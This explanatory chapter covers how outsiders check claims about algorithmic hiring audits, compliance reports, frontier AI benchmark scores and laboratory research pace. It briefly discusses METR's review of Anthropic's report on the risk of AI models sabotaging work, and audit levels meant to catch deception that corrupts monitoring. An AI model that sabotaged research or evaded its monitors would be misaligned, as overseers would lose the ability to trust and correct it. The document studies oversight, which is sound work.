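HireVue's publicity was less careful than ORCAA's report. The company's press release (HireVue, 2021) quoted ORCAA's favourable sentence and described the audited product as "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that it had encouraged the company to choose a challenging one. The release did name the product as an assessment for early-career candidates. According to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid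 A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), HireVue's chief executive said only about 20% of customers used its predictive analytics. HireVue had just over 700 customers, so the audit covered one use of a feature that perhaps 140 of them had chosen.

The release also announced that HireVue had stopped analysing candidates' faces in new assessments. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that the company had decided to phase out facial analysis before ORCAA's audit, though a hurried reader of the release might have credited the audit with the change. Readers who wanted to check the eight-page report had to sign a legal agreement first.

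Critics accused HireVue of using the audit as a publicity stunt. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that the company had been open to any kind of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case. She said the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took, and that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access. ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data. Zuloaga said this was because ORCAA focused on how the algorithm affected people. O'Neil said she could not comment.

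Much of this is compatible. A case can be difficult and still resemble what most candidates go through, and ORCAA may well have preferred a narrow audit. But HireVue called the case "representative", which ORCAA had specifically declined to do. HireVue's publicity was therefore mainly at fault, since ORCAA had stated the audit's scope accurately.

An audit can leave out what a customer most needs to know. *Who audits the auditors* describes an audit of software from Pymetrics that assesses job candidates through games. The auditors examined the code and found it largely free of social bias, but they did not test whether the software picked the best applicants.

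A wider audit takes more of the auditor's time. It also requires the company to hand over code, training data and candidates' records, and the company may learn things it would rather not know. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared a client would lose "plausible deniability" if she found a problem it could not fix. An easier remedy would be a contract that obliges the company to print the auditor's own statement of scope beside any quotation from the report. HireVue would then have struggled to call the audited case representative, but its custom assessments would still have gone unaudited.

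### A measure without a pass mark

HireVue volunteered for its audit. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use to choose among job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates.

Local Law 144 uses the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected. The ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the law does not include that rule or any other threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might then face a case under other discrimination laws.

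The law also leaves much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law does not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An employer could use a tool with a ratio of 0.95 and then reject most of the women it recommends at interview, and an audit of the tool alone would not detect this.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits and published their data, so others can check the counts. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The favourable ratios are hard to interpret, partly because of the data used. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. One auditor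 produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores would give similar ratios for any tool, however biased. Employers may also pool their records, so the audit on a company's website may include few or none of its own applicants.

For tools that score candidates, auditors have to report how many people in each group scored above the median, but few employers use the median as their cutoff for hiring. In the following invented example, the scores of 1,000 men and 1,000 women follow bell curves of equal width, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

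| Candidates who go forward | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the median | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
| Only the top tenth | 122 | 78 | 0.64 |

The published audit would show 0.82, and an employer that interviewed only the top tenth would be well below four-fifths.

Missing information adds to the uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If a applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants are unidentified, the group's selection rate must lie in this range:

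s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the published impact ratio for women is 0.90. Another 30 applicants did not state their sex. If all 30 were women, the ratio would be 0.69 if the tool rejected them all and 1.15 if it selected them all. Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on the most pessimistic assumption. That assumption is unrealistic, because the unidentified applicants cannot all belong to every group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

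### Why so few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The 95% of these employers that published no audit may not all have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its hiring meets the definition. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, be unaware of the law, or be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders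 can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

The published audits may also be a favourable sample, like the lists of successful expert systems, which left out the failures. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the impact ratios in that earlier study were above 0.8. An employer that sees a bad ratio has a reason to keep it private, because the figure could help someone sue for discrimination. A discrimination case can cost much more than the highest fine, which is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

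Fines also matter only if someone imposes them. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the main counts:

- The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.
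- The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the potential violations concerned matters such as the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and may gain from stricter enforcement. Nobody has established any of the 17 potential violations in a hearing. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so the review could not show how many others should have published one and had not.

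The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Its first point is weak if most people who call with a complaint never reach the department. *Null Compliance* had described the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

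Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The law had some effect even before this. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, although the city had not taken action against anyone. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly people made the decisions instead.

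Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers submit audits in a standard format to a public archive. They spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. An archive would be fairly cheap and would preserve the old results, but it would contain nothing from employers that consider themselves exempt. To reach them, a city could make every large employer declare whether it uses such a tool and why it thinks the tool is exempt. Thousands of companies with nothing to report would have to fill in a form, and inspectors would still have to check some of the answers.

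A legal pass mark of 0.8 would supply the missing threshold, but it would also give employers more reason to look for data that produced a pass. The law would also need to specify the data, preferably from the employer's own applicants, judged at the cut-off score it actually uses. Small employers might then have too few applicants for a meaningful result.

### Identical reports and the accusations against Delve

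An audit's scope and criterion don't matter if the auditor did not do the work. Delve, a US start-up valued at $300 million, sold software to help technology firms obtain compliance documents. These included SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company protects its customers' data. Business customers often ask for these reports before they buy.

Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that an anonymous article accused Delve of producing identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and using unaccredited firms overseas to certify its clients. Delve disputed the accusations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Several clients announced they were moving to competitors. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says that the start-up investor Y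 Combinator, which had backed Delve, also "parted ways" with it. Clients and investors may leave to protect their own reputations, so their departures don't prove the accusations.

Delve's explanation could account for only some kinds of similarity. Two honest reports on different companies may well share headings, definitions and descriptions of standard controls, but they should differ in the evidence, such as the employee accounts the auditor examined, the dates and any exceptions found. Someone with access to the reports and the clients' records could compare this evidence and largely settle the question.

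Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same figures in hiring audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI Consulting Group had conducted all the audits with such duplicates, and nearly all concerned HireVue's tools. The law lets employers pool their data, so several companies using the same tool can legitimately publish the same results. But readers could not tell whose applicants the figures described, which was a failure of disclosure.

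The most direct protection against invented evidence is the one used in Gujarat, where a second checker repeats a sample of the work. For a security report, the second checker would have to examine the client's systems again to see whether the controls exist. The client has to let in another outsider, and each check costs money. The client may also change its settings between the audit and the re-check, in which case the second checker cannot tell an invented finding from an outdated one.

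Another proposal would regulate the auditors. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes a plan by the researcher Deborah Raji for a national board that would certify AI auditors and set standards for their work. The plan also includes a national system for reporting incidents, which would help decide which audits are most urgent. A board could exclude unqualified firms and withdraw certification from those that invent evidence. It would also add costs for small auditing firms in a field that has few of them. If the board depended on fees from the auditors it certified, it would have a financial reason to be lenient with them, much as Gujarat's auditors had with the plants that paid them.

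## Checking frontier models' capability claims with public tests

Outsiders need a company's cooperation to repeat an audit. A score on a public test is easier to check, because anyone who can use the model can usually run the test too. Frontier AI companies therefore state many of their capability claims as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. But two people can test the same model honestly and get very different scores, because a score depends on much more than the model.

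### What goes into a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. To play, a language model needs software that sends it the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can use. This software is often called a harness, but here it is called the setup.

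A model can owe much of its score to a setup written for a particular game. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made setup and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% has the same weakness as PROSPECTOR's uranium scores. Tools can also affect results. When ARC Prize let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write and run code, the model wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of guards. The people who had tried the games for comparison had no such tools.

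Most frontier models have an effort setting, which controls how much computation they use before answering. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its combined index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out that Fable led only at its highest effort setting and tied with Astra one level down.

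The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on each try. If the tester allows four independent tries and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the expected score rises to about 94%. The scoring rule also affects the result. ARC-AGI-3 scores players partly on how many moves they make, so a player who finishes a level by trying everything gets less credit than one who works out the rules.

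A model's training data may include the test answers. ARC Prize therefore keeps some tasks hidden and, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, reports the best scores only on those.

### 100% and 70.3% for the same model

In July 2026 OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's official setup made its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%, look worse than it was. According to The Decoder, the setup discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to start its reasoning again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a setup that kept the earlier reasoning and summarised the oldest material when the record grew too long. ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company to keep the comparison fair.

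ARC Prize has since reported results from both kinds of setup. Its standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses the memory features that the model's maker designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels:

| Effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
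|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Effort level made a large difference on the standard setup but little difference with the adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% result, the best of six that averaged 98.3%. Choosing the best effort level added less than two points, compared with 37 points from the choice of setup.

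GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100.00%, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The ranking of the leading models depends on which column a reader looks at:

| Model | With provider's memory features | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
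| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The 97.7% score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results list, which does not name the setup. The run presumably used the adapter, because Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard setup.

The 100% supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with the memory features OpenAI built for it, can reach the top score on unfamiliar games of this type, and it is the more useful figure for a customer who will use those features. The adapter also seems fair to test, since its features are meant for long tasks in general, unlike a setup written for one game. The 70.3% supports a comparison between companies under equal conditions, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead. The 100% is not evidence that OpenAI had the better model, because the three other scores in that column are too close to the maximum to separate the models clearly.

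The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributed the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% to the setup, but its headline exaggerates the setup's role. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and summaries in OpenAI's July test, but scored far below GPT-6 Astra. On the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. ARC Prize's results list shows a rise from 7.78% to 99.95%, which overstates the improvement because the two scores come from different setups.

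ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. Because the median excludes people who gave up, the baseline is probably harder to beat than the typical tester's performance. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system that can learn anything a person can. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made claims about GPT-6 Astra being AGI, which Marcus (2026) disputed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, found the model impressive but thought the key question was how robust its abilities were. ARC Prize agreed that its test, which consists of games, could not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and most real work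 does not. Mowshowitz found that feedback from GPT-6.2 Astra's users was mostly negative. He thought the model solved extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what the user wanted, which the games do not test.

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize is a third party, and its official testing policy describes the procedure:

1. Staff write a configuration file for the model, including its effort level and limits on the length of its output.
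2. They run the hidden games through the company's ordinary online interface, under an agreement that the company will not keep the data.
3. They count a single run and do not average several.
4. They publish the score, with replays of the games.

Anyone can download the testing software and use their own access key to check a model on the public games. Outsiders cannot repeat the official score, because that would require the hidden games. Readers have to trust ARC Prize for the official score and trust the company to keep its promise to delete the games it receives. ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak over time.

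One of ARC-AGI-3's defences is to compare scores on public and hidden tasks. A narrowing gap is treated as a possible sign that the hidden tasks have leaked. This makes sense for the first version of the test, where the public tasks were easier. In ARC-AGI-3 the hidden games are easier, so a leak would normally widen the gap. When scores are near 100%, the comparison reveals very little, because a model that has mastered the games will also do well on both sets.

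ARC Prize accepts donations and free computing credits from AI companies, though it discloses them and gives donors no say over testing. Staff with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about its models. Three academics review the policy, but they do not check every result. ARC Prize has also broken its own rule that each run on the hidden tasks may cost at most $10,000. All 12 runs in the GPT-6 Astra table cost more. A smaller company might reasonably ask whether it would get the same budget, though the overspending does not make the scores wrong.

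The foundation's annual competition protects better against leaks because entrants' programs run without internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the leaderboard visible to entrants during the contest. It used a freely available Chinese model that tested its ideas in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, failed ideas and useful programs in files. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many choices, including further training. These scores are good evidence that a system can score highly without leaked games, although the contest used a different hidden set from the one for commercial models.

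### The best of 27 variants

A company can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their contests.

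"The Leaderboard Illusion," a 2025 paper, found that some companies could test models privately on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one, and choose which results to make public. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The large companies also received far more of the users' questions and votes, which they could use for training. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely available weights shared about 30%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

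A short calculation shows how much private testing could help. Suppose that every variant has a true rating of 1,300 and that each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would give. On average, the highest of N measured ratings is

expected best rating = 1,300 + 10 × m(N)

where m(N) is the average size of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve.

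| Variants tested | m(N) | Expected best rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1,308 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,315 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 1,320 |

The company gains 20 points without improving anything. A model with 20 more points wins only slightly more contests, but it can move up several places when the leaders are close together. To measure the noise, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, and their ratings differed by 17 points.

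LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said any developer could submit models for testing, so it was not unfair to the others if one company submitted more. It also disputed the idea that picking the best variant is mere luck, comparing this to calling a star basketball player's shooting record unfair because he is the best of many players.

Both sides have a point, since variants do differ. If their true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 will score about 28 points above the average, with roughly 14 of those points real and 14 due to luck. Discarding the votes used to choose the winner and rating it on new ones removes the luck while still crediting the company for the real difference. Another remedy would be to publish the scores of all the private variants, but LMArena rejected this because the public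 could not try those models.

New votes don't show how good a released model is if people voted on a different version. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena rating for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked about 30 places lower. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy in the way LMArena expected, and changed the rules to prevent a repeat. Companies can also choose which benchmarks to report. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had chosen its charts for GPT-6.2 to make the model look good, for example by showing the cost of Claude Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting.

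### Who held the answers to FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath in November 2024, a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

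Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented the institute from disclosing the funding earlier and that the institute should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Outsiders could not check that promise, and OpenAI, which benefited from the score, had the answers.

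Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. The gap is not evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computation, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But anyone who bought access to o3 because of OpenAI's score got a model that scored less than half that in an independent test.

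In January 2025 Epoch published the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI, which owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and said it would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. It later added a harder set, Tier 4, and withheld 20 of its 48 problems from OpenAI entirely. This allows a direct check for memorisation, because a model that had learned the answers would do much better on the problems OpenAI held than on the others.

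In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the second version of Tier 4. If that score covers all the problems and Epoch still withholds about 42% of them, memorised answers cannot explain it, because the model would have solved about 95% of the withheld problems even if all its mistakes were among them. If OpenAI could test the model only on the problems it had, the score would be weaker evidence, and Epoch's own result on the withheld problems would be the figure to look for.

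### Freelance projects with human judges

Most paid work is harder to score than puzzles or mathematics problems. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each system gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The system's score is the share of projects that pass.

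In October 2025 the best system passed six of the test's 240 projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the test still had 240 projects, the 95% intervals are about 1% to 5% for the 2025 result and 35% to 48% for Fable's, so chance cannot explain the rise or Fable's lead over the other two.

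Researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, who had created the index, published the first figure. Anthropic published the second in its own product announcement. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test, though Anthropic also reported that its model failed on more than half of the projects.

Such a repeat is expensive because it needs human judges, who may also disagree. The researchers reported that their judges agreed about 94% of the time, compared with 59% in the MYCIN study, but two judges who passed projects at random at the 2.5% pass rate would agree 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 41%, they would agree only about half the time. Agreement between judges is therefore much more informative now than it was in 2025, and a slightly stricter or more lenient panel could change the score by several points.

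The index also leaves out jobs that require much discussion with the client. A freelancer may spend hours finding out what the client wants, which is what users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained about. So the 41.3% figure doesn't measure how much freelance work AI could take over. It could also understate AI's usefulness, since a client might accept a slightly worse result for a small fraction of the price.

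### Forecasts that were too low

Public tests also let people check predictions about AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

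Todd also included his own forecasts. He had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. By Todd's count, the companies passed $100 billion in July.

The revenue forecast is valuable because it doesn't depend on the test setup, although revenue measures demand rather than ability. Forecasts of benchmark scores are harder to judge fairly. Someone who predicted in July that no model would exceed 70% on ARC-AGI-3 by October would have been right on the standard setup and badly wrong with the adapter. But a forecast of 32% when the result was 94% would be wrong on any setup, and the errors Todd found were mostly in the same direction.

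ARC Prize made a similar mistake about its own test. Before the launch in March 2026, it expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people, even when they solved a game. By September, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter needed about half as many moves as people.

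## Verifying claims that rest on a laboratory's private evidence

Outsiders can run public tests on a model that a company sells, but not on one it keeps for its own staff, and a released model's answers do not show how fast the company's research is moving. Testing the public product can also mislead outsiders about a company's safeguards. Anthropic uses filters to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. An outsider who tried dangerous requests on the public product in those months could have found the filters working without learning that they were off for contractors.

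### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company can give. The table gives their cost estimates, which they called very uncertain.

| Level and cost | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited ($300,000 to $600,000) | Weeks to a few months; online use of several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
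| 2. Moderate ($1 million or more) | Months; partial access to a model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing power; interviews across departments | Carelessness; hand-picked favourable results; policies that staff do not follow | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High (several million dollars a year) | Years; full access to all models; the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
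| 4. Very high (several million dollars a year) | Continuous; several independent teams; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At the first, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At the second, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model being audited is the one customers use, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. In a very high-stakes situation, even a third-level audit would not satisfy someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could. The fourth level is for cases like that, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

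Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Only the first was feasible when they wrote. They expected the second to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the other two might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon.

The largest companies have little reason to object to the cost of an audit. A $1 million audit would cost about 0.001% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in July 2026. The same fee could be a serious burden for a small developer, and an audit would also take up staff time at any company.

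Secrecy is a more serious problem. Thieves have stolen research from at least two frontier AI companies, and giving an auditor full access creates another way for a model or research method to leak. If rival companies share an auditor, what it learns at one could also reach the other. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and that only part of the team see the most sensitive material. Software exists that would let each side keep its secrets, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tried it only on small systems that were not in real use. A company could also use secrecy as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a rule from financial auditing, that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

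The supply of auditors will probably be the hardest thing to increase quickly. A third-level audit needs several accredited teams that stay for years and take no money from the company. Few organisations have the expertise. Staff from some of them, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, contributed to the proposal. They know the work well but would also gain from demand for it.

### How METR came to study Anthropic's pace

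METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials of programmers' speed, had earlier examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered the exercise a step towards rigorous outside scrutiny, but warned that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

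The next year METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company on this evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers of the report could not have done the same check, because it relied substantially on unpublished test suites, monitoring and survey responses.

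METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could speed up research a great deal while people still did much of the work, and METR's next study examined this possibility.

### The question and the data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, headcount and employees' use of AI.

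The scores of unreleased models were especially valuable. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. The scores of the newer internal models made that explanation much less plausible.

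*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. The study falls between the first and second levels of the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed. It had the interviews and much of the internal data of a second-level audit, but not the hands-on work with the models or the review of how the company allocated computing power.

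Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who depended on fees, METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR does depend on access, however, and it acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its access in future. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

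### About twice as fast

METR's published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the growth of this number before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
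| Main index with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The range in the second row is wide because a combined index needs an assumption about how much harder one task is than another. Suppose that in one year the models learn to solve tasks rated 10 points harder than before, and in the next year tasks rated 19 points harder still, which gives a speed-up of 1.9. If another rating puts the second group only 11 points higher, the speed-up for the same models is 1.1. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The 95% interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about task difficulty.

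METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also noted that the models already solve most tasks in many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

The estimates are good evidence that progress had sped up, since even the lowest is above 1, but they do not establish that it had doubled. Most of the team accepted a figure of about two. The estimate also applies only to "well-specified" tasks, which a computer can mark. A company could get much better at these without improving as much at deciding which research is worth doing.

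### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the factors multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74.

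Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, where people voted with emoji, the average answer was that the best internal model made staff about 12 times faster at their own work.

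In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a two-step calculation to explain why a twelvefold gain for individuals can be compatible with a doubling for the company. Cotra works for METR but took no part in the study.

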